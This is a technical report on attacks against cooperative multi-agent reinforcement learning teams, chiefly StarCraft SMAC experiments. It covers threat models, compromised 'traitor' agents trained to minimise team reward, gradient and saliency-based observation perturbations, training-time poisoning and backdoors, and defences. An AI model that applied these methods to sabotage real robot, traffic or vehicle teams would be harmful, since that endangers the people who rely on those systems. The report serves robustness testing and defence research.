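# How one compromised agent can defeat a cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning team

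## How cooperative teams are trained and tested

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents, by trial and error, to maximise one shared reward. An agent is a program that takes in an observation and picks an action at each time step. It may steer a robot, time a traffic light or command one soldier in a computer game. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists warehouse robots, traffic signals, drones and power systems among the applications.

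Teams trained in this way can become very good at their task while depending heavily on each member. That dependence became a research subject after *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska et al., 2020) showed that distorting one agent's observations reduced a StarCraft team's win rate from 98.9% to 0%. The meaning of such a figure depends on how the team learned to play and how the test counts a win.

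### The decision problem

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, set it out for StarCraft. With small changes of notation, a team of $n$ agents looks for the policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n$ that achieve

$$\max_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,\mathbf{u}_t)\Big],\qquad \mathbf{u}_t=(u^1_t,\dots,u^n_t),\quad u^i_t\sim\pi^i(\cdot\mid\tau^i_t).$$

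Here $s_t$ is the true state of the environment at time step $t$. Agent $i$ picks an action $u^i_t$, and the $n$ actions together form the joint action $\mathbf{u}_t$. The state and the joint action determine the reward $r$, a single number for the whole team, and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent $i$ receives a private observation $o^i_t$ instead of $s_t$, and $\tau^i_t$ is the history of what it has observed and done so far. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, the value that Samvelyan and colleagues use, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance in the environment and in the policies.

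The reward has no index $i$ because all agents share it. One agent's bad action therefore lowers everyone's reward, and the reward alone doesn't show which agent was responsible. Each agent's policy depends only on its own history, so a teammate's odd behavior can affect an agent's choices only through what that agent observes.

Only tiny problems can be solved exactly. Amato notes that solving a finite Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which in practice means computation that grows doubly exponentially. Amato adds that no known method of learning from experience alone guarantees the best joint policy. The teams in the experiments play well, but nobody has shown that they play optimally.

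### Training together, acting alone

Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm has access to the full state and every agent's history. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAPPO, the algorithms that attackers have targeted most often, all follow this approach.

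VDN, QMIX and QTRAN are forms of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as the discounted reward to expect from taking it now and the best available actions afterwards. The policy takes the action with the highest value. Ideally, a team would have a value $Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u})$ for every joint action $\mathbf{u}$, where $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ collects all the agents' histories, but there are far too many joint actions for this to be practical. In a StarCraft battle of eight against eight, each unit has 14 actions (four moves, a stop, a no-op for dead units and an attack on each of eight enemies), so the team has $14^8$, or about 1.5 billion, joint actions at each step. Valuing each agent's actions separately would need only 112 values.

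So the algorithms learn individual values $Q_i$ and a way to combine them. The combination has to satisfy a condition that Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named Individual-Global-Max: if every agent takes the action with its own highest $Q_i$, the result must be the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$. Value decomposition networks (VDN), from Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, meet the condition by plain addition:

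$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u})=Q_1(\tau^1,u^1)+Q_2(\tau^2,u^2)+\dots+Q_n(\tau^n,u^n).$$

A sum is largest when each term is largest, so the agents can choose separately and still select the joint action with the highest estimated value. Training compares the sum with the shared reward and passes the error back into each agent's network, so no agent needs its own reward.

Addition is restrictive, though. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, under a single constraint:

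$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

QMIX requires that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, which is enough to satisfy the Individual-Global-Max condition. It enforces this constraint by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. Other networks compute those weights from the full state, so the influence of each agent's value can vary with the situation. After training, the agents do not need the mixing network.

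A two-step game from the same paper illustrates the difference. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe game, which pays 7 whatever the two agents do, and a risky game, which pays 8 if both choose action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A sum of one value per agent cannot reproduce the risky game's payoffs, because in any additive table the entries for (A, A) and (B, B) must have the same total as those for (A, B) and (B, A), and here the totals are 8 and 2. The closest additive fit gives (B, B) a value of 6.5. VDN learned a value of 6.51 for that pair, which is below 7, so it chose the safe game and earned 7. QMIX learned a value of 8.00, chose the risky game and earned 8.

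QMIX still cannot exactly represent tasks in which one agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. QTRAN drops both the additive and the monotonic restrictions. It learns an unrestricted joint value alongside the sum of the individual values, and extra terms in its training loss push the two towards the same best joint action. Son and colleagues say it works for any task that satisfies the condition, but Amato argues that their proofs do not show it is this general. The added generality has not helped much in StarCraft, where Samvelyan and colleagues found that QTRAN learned far more slowly than VDN and QMIX in one easy battle and did not perform well in another.

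MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) learns policies directly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy and turns an agent's observations into probabilities over its actions. The critic uses global information to estimate how much reward the team should expect. When the outcome is better than the estimate, training raises the probabilities of the actions that produced it, and a limit on the ratio between new and old probabilities keeps each change small. The critic is used only during training, so it can use information that no agent will have later.

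When the agents have the same kinds of observation and action, they normally share one actor and one critic. Samvelyan and colleagues likewise use one set of network parameters for the whole team in their value-based experiments. Sharing speeds up learning, but an attacker who copies one agent's network then also has every teammate's.

None of these training objectives contains a term for a member that turns against the team. In the value-based StarCraft experiments, each agent explores by taking random actions, always at first and then less and less often, down to 5% of the time. This gives the team some practice with a teammate's occasional mistakes, but none with a teammate that chooses every action to make the team lose.

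### The test tasks

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is a set of small battles that Samvelyan and colleagues built on the strategy game StarCraft II, with combat but no economy to manage. A separate agent controls each unit of the learning team, and the game's own scripted program controls the enemy at the "very difficult" setting. Each unit can observe within a radius of nine and attack within a radius of six. For every ally and enemy in view, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type, and for allies also their last action. It cannot distinguish a teammate outside its observation radius from a dead one. An attacker who controls one unit can influence nearby teammates through these observations, because the unit's position and last action are direct inputs to their policies.

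A map's name lists the units, with m for Marine, s for Stalker, z for Zealot and c for Colossus. In 2s3z, for example, each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots. Where the sides differ, the learning team comes first. Yu and colleagues report the win rates below for teams under no attack, as medians over six training runs. The MAPPO figures are for the version whose critic receives both global and agent-specific features, with duplicates removed.

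| Map | Learning team | Enemy | One agent's share of the team | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 Marines | the same | 33% | 100.0% | 96.9% |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | 20% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| 8m | 8 Marines | the same | 12.5% | 100.0% | 97.7% |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 11% | 100.0% | 96.1% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | 10% | 96.9% | 95.3% |
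| 25m | 25 Marines | the same | 4% | 100.0% | 85.9% |

An attack on one agent thus targets a third of the team on 3m and a twenty-fifth on 25m. On maps with mixed unit types, the effect also depends on which agent is attacked. Rashid and colleagues observed that QMIX teams on 2s3z sent their Zealots forward to block the enemy's Zealots while the Stalkers fired from a safe distance. If a Zealot leaves that line, the team loses a fighter and the Stalkers behind it are exposed.

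SMAC's standard reward gives a team points for damaging enemy units, for each kill and for winning the battle. In an earlier version of the battles, against an enemy of medium strength, Rashid and colleagues gave 10 points per kill and 200 for killing every opponent, then scaled the rewards so that a team could collect at most 20 per game. Later papers report rewards on the same scale. Because a team gets points for damage even when it loses, it can collect a fair part of the 20 points without ever winning.

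The win rate is the share of test games in which the team kills every enemy within the time limit; running out of time counts as a defeat. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend 32 test games per evaluation, so each game is worth about three percentage points. A team with a true win rate of 9% would still lose all 32 games about one time in twenty, so a reported 0% from a single batch of that size shows only that the team rarely wins. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Gorsane and colleagues, in a meta-analysis of 75 papers cited by Amato, found that published results for the same algorithm on the same SMAC map differ substantially and that a third of the papers give no measure of uncertainty. The fall from the unattacked to the attacked win rate within one study is therefore more reliable evidence than a difference between two studies.

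In the multi-agent particle tasks, small discs move about a flat square. In *Spread*, each agent must go to a different landmark so that the team covers them all. In *Comm*, a speaker tells a listener which landmark to approach. These tasks have no win rate, so researchers report the total reward per episode. In *Spread*, according to Yu and colleagues, that total ranges from below −200 to 0. An attack lowers the total, but judging how bad a given drop is requires some knowledge of the task.

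Multi-agent MuJoCo uses simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine. As Amato describes it, a robot's joints are divided among separate agents, each of which observes only part of the body. Each agent's actions are continuous values, while a StarCraft unit chooses from a short list. The agents are also physically connected, so one that drives a knee the wrong way moves the body that all the others are trying to balance. StarCraft units can keep fighting when one of them wanders off.

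### Adversarial examples and adversarial policies

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a neural network produce a wrong output. Goodfellow and colleagues devised a quick way to compute one, the fast gradient sign method. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the observation of an agent in a team. In the notation used above, and leaving out the earlier history,

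$$\tilde{o}^i=o^i-\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{o^i}\,Q_i(o^i,u^*)\big),$$

where $u^*$ is the action the agent would otherwise take. The gradient $\nabla_{o^i}Q_i$ shows, for each feature of the observation, whether a small increase would raise or lower the value of $u^*$. The sign function keeps only the direction, and every feature then moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that makes $u^*$ look worse. Guo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05. To a first approximation the value of $u^*$ falls by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, so that many tiny changes add up; the observation in the experiment by Lin and colleagues had 96 features.

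In this form, the method only makes the preferred action less likely. It does not select the replacement, which may be harmless. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that frequent wrong actions are not enough to defeat a team, because the errors must occur where they affect long-term reward.

An adversarial policy learns which actions do damage. The idea comes from two-player contests, in which Gleave and colleagues kept one player's trained policy fixed and trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent did not alter the other player's inputs, but its moves in the game alone could lead the fixed policy into unintended and often harmful actions.

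Guo and colleagues place the attacker inside the team by taking control of one agent, which they call a "traitor". They hold the other agents' policies fixed and reward the traitor when its own side suffers losses. Because the other agents no longer learn, they act as part of the traitor's environment, and training the traitor becomes an ordinary single-agent problem of finding the policy that minimizes the team's expected reward. This training requires many practice games but no access to the teammates' parameters.

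The literature has no settled names for the agent under attack and its teammates. Lin and colleagues use "victim" for the agent whose observations they alter. In work on adversarial policies, "victim" means the policy that stays fixed while the attacker learns, which in a team describes the members the attacker has left alone. In this report, the compromised agent is the team member whose observations, actions or training the attacker tampers with, and the loyal teammates are the other members, who keep following their trained policies.

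## What the attacker controls, knows and can spend

A win rate under attack is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which specifies what the attacker controls, what it knows, when it acts and how much it may change. Two studies that each attack one agent of a StarCraft team can test very different things. One attacker may have a copy of the agent's network and rewrite the agent's input at every step, while another can only add noise to a sensor it cannot read.

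### Channel, knowledge, time and budget

The channel is where the attacker tampers. Guo and colleagues derive three channels from the parts of the decision problem: an agent's observations, actions and rewards. In an observation attack, the attacker alters the compromised agent's input, and the agent then uses its trained policy to choose its own action. In a takeover, the attacker chooses the agent's actions directly. Tampering with the reward works only while the team is learning, because a trained policy does not take the reward as an input. An attacker present during training can also corrupt the observations and actions the team learns from.

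*SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of 57 papers on attacks and defences at deployment, divides the channels more finely. Besides altered observations and altered actions, it lists altered messages between agents, false messages, and natural adversarial examples, in which an attacker uses legal moves to create situations that the target handles badly. It acknowledges that the categories overlap, since a message is both an action of the sender and part of the receiver's observation. A takeover inside a team also counts as both altered actions and a natural adversarial example, because it replaces one agent's actions and affects the loyal teammates through legal moves that they can see. The StarCraft agents described above exchange no messages. For teams that do, *Finding the Weakest Link*, also by Standen, Kim and Szabo, attacks the communication of a single victim and uses gradients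 to pick the messages, the agent and the time steps.

A white-box attacker has the attacked policy's parameters, so it can compute the gradients needed for attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. A black-box attacker lacks those parameters and usually relies on a surrogate, its own network that stands in for the target. This works because an input that fools one network often fools another that learned the same task. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) points out that the attacker must either train the surrogate in the team's own training environment or collect pairs of observations and actions for it to imitate. The paper studies two attackers who can do neither. One reads and alters the agents' observations but never sees an action. The other adds changes to observations it cannot read, and knows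 only the number of agents, the length of an observation and the range of its values.

Query access lies between these extremes. Lin and colleagues note that their attack could use finite differences instead of gradients. The attacker would alter one feature at a time and measure how the action values change. With 96 features, a single gradient estimate would take 97 queries. The agent would also have to return its action values as well as its chosen action.

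The label "black-box" can be misleading, because an attacker without access to the loyal teammates' policy parameters may still need many practice games with those policies. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the label for a takeover of this kind. The attacker sees the full state and its own reward during practice, but only its agent's local observations during the attack. Andam and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who gets no practice.

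An attack at training time changes what the team learns. It may leave the team bad at its task in general, or it may plant a backdoor, a harmful response that appears only when the attacker shows the agent a trigger. Zheng and colleagues, for example, poison a team by manipulating one agent while it trains. An attack at deployment targets a team whose policies no longer change, though the attacker may train for as long as it likes beforehand. Andam and colleagues sort eight earlier attacks by time, knowledge and target, and they list Hu and Zhang's sparse attack on actions as a training-time attack. That looks like a mistake, because Hu and Zhang train only the attacker.

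The budget limits how much the attacker may change. For observations, the usual limit is a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so no feature may change by more than $\epsilon$. Some studies instead limit the sum of the absolute changes over all features, which is the $\ell_1$ norm. These limits allow quite different attacks. With 96 features, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 permits a total change of 4.8, spread evenly over all of them. An $\ell_1$ budget of 4.8 would also let the attacker change just three features by 1.6 each, which is most of the way across a range from −1 to 1.

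A takeover normally has no limit on size, because the attacker can choose any action available to the agent. The budget instead limits how many agents the attacker controls and for how many time steps. Attacks can be compared by counting agent-steps, where one agent-step is one agent acting at one time step. A 40-step battle with eight agents has 320 agent-steps. Controlling one agent throughout uses 40 of them, or 12.5%, and so does controlling all eight agents for five steps. A sparse attack is limited to few time steps, few agents or both.

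Even when an attacker can compromise only one agent, it matters who chooses that agent. Lin and colleagues assume that the choice is made in advance, because an intruder in a distributed system may gain access to only one node. The attacker in Li and colleagues' minority-influence paper cannot choose either. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a taxonomy of threats to systems of interacting AI agents, treats the attacker's position among the agents as a separate dimension, because position determines whom the attacker can influence directly or indirectly. The same is true in StarCraft, where a unit on the front line and a unit that no other agent can see differ in whom they can influence.

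### The attacker's objective

Let $i$ be the compromised agent, and let $\nu$ be the attack, a rule that turns what the attacker knows at each step into a change. The set $\mathcal{B}$ contains every attack that the threat model and its budget allow. In the notation used for the team's own problem, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{B}}\ J(\nu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,\mathbf{u}_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad u^j_t\sim\pi^j(\cdot\mid\tau^j_t)\ \text{ for every } j\neq i.$$

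The constraint keeps the loyal policies fixed, and the channel settles how agent $i$ acts. Write $\tilde o^i_t$ for the altered observation, $\tilde\tau^i_t$ for the resulting false history and $k_t$ for everything that the attacker knows at step $t$. Then

$$\text{observation attack:}\quad u^i_t\sim\pi^i(\cdot\mid\tilde\tau^i_t),\quad \lVert\tilde o^i_t-o^i_t\rVert\le\epsilon;\qquad\qquad \text{takeover:}\quad u^i_t\sim\nu(\cdot\mid k_t).$$

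As noted above, teammates with fixed policies count as part of the attacker's environment, which leaves a single-agent problem. Writing that problem out means averaging over the teammates' choices. Let $x$ combine the true state $s$ with the loyal teammates' histories, which have to be included because their policies depend on them, and let $P$ give the probabilities of the next state. For a takeover, the new environment has

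$$\bar P(s'\mid x,u^i)=\sum_{\mathbf{u}^{-i}}P(s'\mid s,u^i,\mathbf{u}^{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi^j(u^j\mid\tau^j),$$

$$\bar r(x,u^i)=-\sum_{\mathbf{u}^{-i}}r(s,u^i,\mathbf{u}^{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi^j(u^j\mid\tau^j),$$

where $\mathbf{u}^{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. There is one agent, one action and one reward, so any ordinary reinforcement learning method applies. Lin and colleagues train their attacker with a deep Q-network, and Guo and colleagues use a version with memory. For an observation attack the same step works with the alteration as the attacker's action and $\pi^i$ as one more part of the environment.

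*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses this reduction to prove that every team with fixed policies has a worst possible attacker. The proof also covers several compromised agents, each with its own observations. In that case the attackers face a decentralised problem like the team's own, which can no longer be treated as single-agent learning.

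Even when a worst attacker is proven to exist, training only approximates it, so the damage measured in an experiment is a lower bound on what the threat model permits. Experimenters also adjust the attacker's objective. SMAC's standard reward ignores damage to the team's own units, so Guo and colleagues reverse its sign and also reward their attacker for allied losses.

"Fixed" means that the loyal teammates' rule for choosing actions doesn't change, though their actions still depend on what they see. If they kept learning during the attack, the attacker's environment would change and the reduction would fail.

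### Why a takeover does at least as much harm

Suppose that an observation attack and a takeover both strike agent $i$, at the same time steps, and that the takeover attacker knows at each step at least what the observation attacker knows. Then

$$\min_{\text{takeovers}}J\ \le\ \min_{\text{observation attacks}}J\ \le\ J(\text{no attack}).$$

The inequality on the right is immediate, because an observation attacker may leave the input alone.

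The left inequality holds because a takeover attacker can reproduce any observation attack. At each step, an observation attack produces a false history, and the agent draws its action from $\pi^i(\cdot\mid\tilde\tau^i_t)$. A takeover attacker can run the same attack in private, feed the false history to a copy of $\pi^i$ and carry out the action the copy selects. Agent $i$ then takes each action with the same probability as under the observation attack. The loyal teammates follow the same policies in both cases, so if the two games have the same probabilities up to step $t$, they have the same probabilities at step $t+1$. By induction, the whole games have the same probabilities and therefore the same expected reward. The minimum expected reward over takeovers thus cannot be higher than the minimum over observation attacks, and it may be lower because takeovers also include actions that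 no permitted change of input would induce.

The attacker does not strictly need a copy of $\pi^i$, because a learner could in principle find the imitating policy by trial and error. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, altering observations reduced reward by 10.62 points, almost as much as the 10.65 points lost to direct control.

The comparison between taking over agents and falsifying their observations holds only when both attacks target the same agents. It does not establish whether taking over one agent is more powerful than adding noise to the sensors of ten. If agents send messages computed from their observations, a false observation also produces a false message, so the takeover attacker must control messages as well as actions for the comparison to hold.

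The condition on knowledge matters just as much, as a made-up example shows. A robot stands at a fork. A teammate is equally likely to be in the left or the right corridor, and the robot cannot see which. Waiting earns the team 10, entering the empty corridor earns 8, and entering the occupied one causes a collision and earns 0. The robot's only input is a signal between −1 and 1. Its policy is to go left if the signal is below −0.1, go right if it is above 0.1, and otherwise wait. The signal is 0, so without an attack the robot waits and the team earns 10.

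An observation attacker who knows where the teammate is, and may shift the signal by 0.2, sends the robot into the occupied corridor every time. The team earns 0. A takeover attacker who sees only the robot's own input reads 0 in both cases and has to guess. Going left, going right or tossing a coin all give an expected reward of

$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 8=4.$$

The attacker with the weaker channel does more harm because it also knows the teammate's position. If the takeover attacker learns that position, it can bring the reward down to 0 as well, so it does at least as much harm as the attacker with the weaker channel.

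An experiment that finds the opposite order therefore doesn't refute the claim. On a map with eleven Marines, Guo and colleagues' QMIX team won 2 of 32 games under a takeover and none under an observation attack, but chance could easily produce that gap. Their takeover attacker had also learned from local observations alone, and their observation attack may have affected more than one unit, since they describe perturbing "the observation of agents".

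In a Byzantine failure, a member may act arbitrarily and the others do not know which member it is. In the Byzantine-robustness paper, Li and colleagues argue that a team prepared for takeovers should also withstand observation attacks. They reason that altered observations do harm only through the actions that follow, so uncertainty about observations reduces to uncertainty about actions.

Li and colleagues compared their own defence, EIR-MAPPO, with RMAAC, by He and colleagues. EIR-MAPPO is a version of MAPPO that trains against takeovers while each agent estimates which teammates are compromised. RMAAC trains against corrupted observations. The comparison covered a matrix game, a food-gathering task and a StarCraft battle of four Marines against three, with five training runs per method and an attack on each agent in turn. EIR-MAPPO withstood altered observations even though it had not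 trained on them. RMAAC also withstood them but failed against takeovers.

The ordering predicts that asymmetry, but the experiment does not isolate the cause, because the two methods trained on different attacks and only EIR-MAPPO estimates who is compromised. The word "reduces" is also slightly too strong. If a team keeps a certain reward under the worst takeover of an agent, it keeps at least that much under any observation attack on the same agent by an equally informed attacker. But a defence aimed at observations might do better still by keeping the agent from being misled, which preparing the teammates for a takeover does not do.

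### Who could mount such an attack

In the minority-influence paper, Li and colleagues object that observation attacks assume too much, because most require the target's parameters and complete control over its input. To attack a self-driving car, for example, an attacker would need the weights of the car's network and the ability to change any pixel of the camera image at every time step. They suggest that an attacker would be more likely to join the system, by enrolling as a worker in a cluster that shares computing resources, driving its own car among the others, or hijacking an existing agent. The attacker would then need only to take physically possible actions.

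An attacker who has broken into a robot and can read its network and rewrite its input at every step can probably command its motors too, which does at least as much harm as altering its observations. White-box observation attacks make most sense for an attacker who can reach the target's sensors but not its controls, and who obtained the weights elsewhere, by capturing another robot with the same shared network or by buying the same product.

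Joining a team, however, moves much of the difficulty from carrying out the attack to preparing for it. The attacker in the minority-influence paper practises in a simulator. An attacker in a real system would have to practise on the live system, where failures may attract attention, or build a copy accurate enough for what it learns there to work on the real one.

Andam and colleagues take away most of the attacker's knowledge but keep its access to observations. They compare an attacker who reads and alters observations to a man in the middle of a communication link, and one who alters them without reading them to someone who spoofs a GPS or LiDAR sensor. They state that they do not study how the attacker gains this access. In their main experiments, the attacker has access to every agent's observations.

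Standen and colleagues compare the feasibility of different attacks. Altering messages may be easier than altering observations, because intercepting network traffic is an established technique. Sending false messages is easier still because it requires no interception. Human observers often cannot read the messages that agents learn to send, so an attacker may not need to keep its changes small. They consider acting in the environment through legal moves the most feasible attack, but also the hardest to do well and the least effective. Their judgement about effectiveness is based on contests between opponents, whereas a compromised team member has teammates who rely on it.

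A worst-case test need not resemble a likely attack. The method in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) needs the agents' action values, but the paper points out that developers who test their systems before deployment have white-box access anyway. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* suggests that a worst-case assumption about attackers may suit multi-agent systems. Li and colleagues also offer their minority-influence attack as a testing tool.

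The reply is sound for testing. If the test found the strongest attack possible with full access, a team that withstands it will also withstand any attacker with less access. A failure is harder to interpret, because it shows that a harmful sequence of inputs or actions exists but not whether anyone outside the laboratory could produce it. The objection about access therefore still applies to studies that justify their attacks by the risk to traffic lights or self-driving cars. Worst-case attacks can also miss ordinary faults. Gross and colleagues observe that most testing of cooperative teams has looked for damage from tampered inputs or actions and has neglected states in which the agents fail to coordinate even without interference.

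The table places the main attacks on the four axes. "Practice" means training games with the loyal teammates, whose policies stay fixed. The entries for Zheng and colleagues and for Hu and Zhang follow Andam and colleagues' classification, except for the time of Hu and Zhang's attack.

| Study | Channel | Knowledge | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Observation | Practice, then the compromised agent's parameters and observations | Deployment | One agent, every step; change grows until the attack succeeds or reaches a maximum |
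| Guo and colleagues, state test | Observation | Gradients | Deployment | 0.05 per feature |
| Guo and colleagues, action test | Takeover | Practice with local observations only | Deployment | One agent, every step |
| Guo and colleagues, reward test | Reward | None of the model | Training | Sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each episode |
| Li and colleagues, minority influence | Takeover | Practice with full state and reward, then local observations | Deployment | One agent, not of the attacker's choosing |
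| Li and colleagues, Byzantine robustness | Takeover | Practice, then local observations | Deployment | One agent, chosen before the episode starts |
| Andam and colleagues, reading attacker | Observation | All agents' observations | Deployment | $\epsilon$ per feature; all agents or a subset |
| Andam and colleagues, blind attacker | Observation | Number of agents, length and range of observations | Deployment | $\epsilon$ per feature; all agents or a subset |
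| Standen and colleagues, *Finding the Weakest Link* | Messages | Gradients | Deployment | One victim; selected messages and steps |
| Hu and Zhang | Action | Full access | Deployment | Few agents, few steps |
| Zheng and colleagues | Observation | Observations, actions and rewards, no parameters | Training | One agent |

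## Perturbing one agent's observations in StarCraft

Lin and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this kind of observation attack. They targeted a team trained with QMIX and playing 2s3z, a map where each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots. The attacker altered only one Stalker's observations.

2s3z is an easy map by SMAC's standards. Samvelyan and colleagues report a median win rate of 99% for QMIX on it. Even a hand-written rule that has the whole team shoot at the nearest enemy until it dies, then turn to the next, won 90% of 1,000 games. The team that Lin and colleagues attacked was therefore winning comfortably before the attack.

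The Stalker's network takes 96 numbers as input. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 80 observation features and 11 actions for this map. The other 16 inputs are probably 11 that encode the agent's last action and five that identify which of the five agents the shared network is controlling. Most of the 80 features describe the nine other units. Samvelyan and colleagues divide every feature by its maximum, so a relative position runs from −1 at one edge of the agent's sight to 1 at the other.

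The network also has a memory. In the standard SMAC set-up, a recurrent layer passes 64 numbers from each time step to the next, so a false observation can also influence the agent's choices at later steps.

### Why a direct gradient attack fails

Gradient attacks work well against image classifiers, whose error is a smooth function of the pixels, but they fail against a cooperative team for several reasons. In the team version, an attacker uses the network's parameters to compute how the team's reward changes with each input feature, then moves every feature in the direction that lowers the reward.

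One is that the attacker has no usable estimate of the reward. The obvious candidate is the team's own value function, which Q-learning trains towards

$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol\tau_t,\mathbf u_t)=\mathbb E\Big[r_t+\gamma\max_{\mathbf u'}Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol\tau_{t+1},\mathbf u')\Big].$$

Taking the maximum on the right amounts to assuming that every agent will choose well from the next step on. This is roughly true without an attack but false under one that lasts the whole battle, because the attacker will interfere with the Stalker at every later step too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team's value is 12.0 if the Stalker fires now and 11.9 if it steps back. The difference of 0.1 is what the team loses if the Stalker steps back once and then promptly returns to the fight. If the attacker makes the Stalker step back forty times in a row, the team loses everything the Stalker would have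 contributed, and neither value reflects that loss.

The reward also has no useful gradient with respect to the Stalker's input. The Stalker takes whichever action has the highest $Q_i$, so a small change in its input usually leaves the action and the reward unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. When a change is large enough to give another action the highest $Q_i$, the reward jumps, but the gradient does not predict this. The StarCraft game engine, which determines the reward that follows from an action, does not supply derivatives either.

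An attacker could instead make the agent choose wrongly as often as possible, but a wrong action may be harmless. For example, a Stalker that pauses while its weapon reloads barely hurts the team. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, attack each agent's own value $Q_i$, relying on QMIX's rule that lowering $Q_i$ can never raise $Q_{tot}$. This makes the calculation easier, but $Q_i$ relies on the same assumption of good play afterwards.

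The small number of features also makes the attack harder, because the gradient sign method relies on the combined effect of many tiny changes. An agent that plays Atari games from the screen typically receives 84 × 84 pixels from each of four frames, or 28,224 inputs. With 96 inputs of similar influence, each would have to change almost 300 times as much to produce the same total effect.

### Learning which action to induce

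Lin and colleagues first work out which action by the Stalker would hurt the team most in the long run, then look for a change to its input that makes it choose that action.

The first step trains an adversarial policy for the Stalker, using the negative of the team's reward. The attacker's network learns from whole battles in which it keeps control, so its value estimates include the combined effect of stepping back forty times in a row. This removes the first difficulty. It also discourages harmless errors, which gain the attacker nothing. The attacker learns from the rewards it collects, so no gradient has to pass through the game engine.

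The most harmful action may, however, be one that the Stalker's network ranks far below its favourite, so that only a drastic change of input would bring it to the top. Lin and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss that favours actions which are easy to induce. In schematic form, with $Q_\theta$ for the attacker's network and $\hat u$ for the action it names,

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(-r_t+\gamma\max_{u'}Q_\theta(o_{t+1},u')-Q_\theta(o_t,\hat u_t)\big)^2\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_u p_\theta(u\mid o_t)\,d(o_t,u)\Big].$$

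The first term is the usual Q-learning error, with the reward reversed. In the second, $p_\theta(u\mid o_t)$ is the weight that the attacker's network gives to action $u$, and $d(o_t,u)$ measures how hard it would be to make the Stalker choose that action. A simple measure would be the gap between the Stalker's highest value and its value for $u$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this difficulty counts. If $\lambda$ is zero, the attacker ignores difficulty. If $\lambda$ is very large, the attacker picks the action that the Stalker was going to take anyway, because that action has a gap of zero, and the attack does nothing. At values in between, the penalty matters most when two actions would do nearly the same harm, because the attacker then prefers the one that needs the smaller perturbation.

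The attacker can choose only those of the 11 actions that the game allows at that moment. Before the armies meet, for example, no enemy is within shooting range, so the attacker can only choose to move the Stalker in one of four directions or make it stop.

### Changing the input until the agent chooses that action

For the second step Lin and colleagues adapted the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, a method from image classification that alters a few influential inputs instead of all of them. The attacker computes how each action's value responds to each feature, which for this Stalker means 11 × 96, or 1,056, derivatives. In its usual form, the method then scores features in pairs. For a pair $(p,q)$ and a target action $\hat u$, let

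$$\alpha_{pq}=\frac{\partial Q(\hat u)}{\partial o_p}+\frac{\partial Q(\hat u)}{\partial o_q},\qquad \beta_{pq}=\sum_{u\neq\hat u}\Big(\frac{\partial Q(u)}{\partial o_p}+\frac{\partial Q(u)}{\partial o_q}\Big).$$

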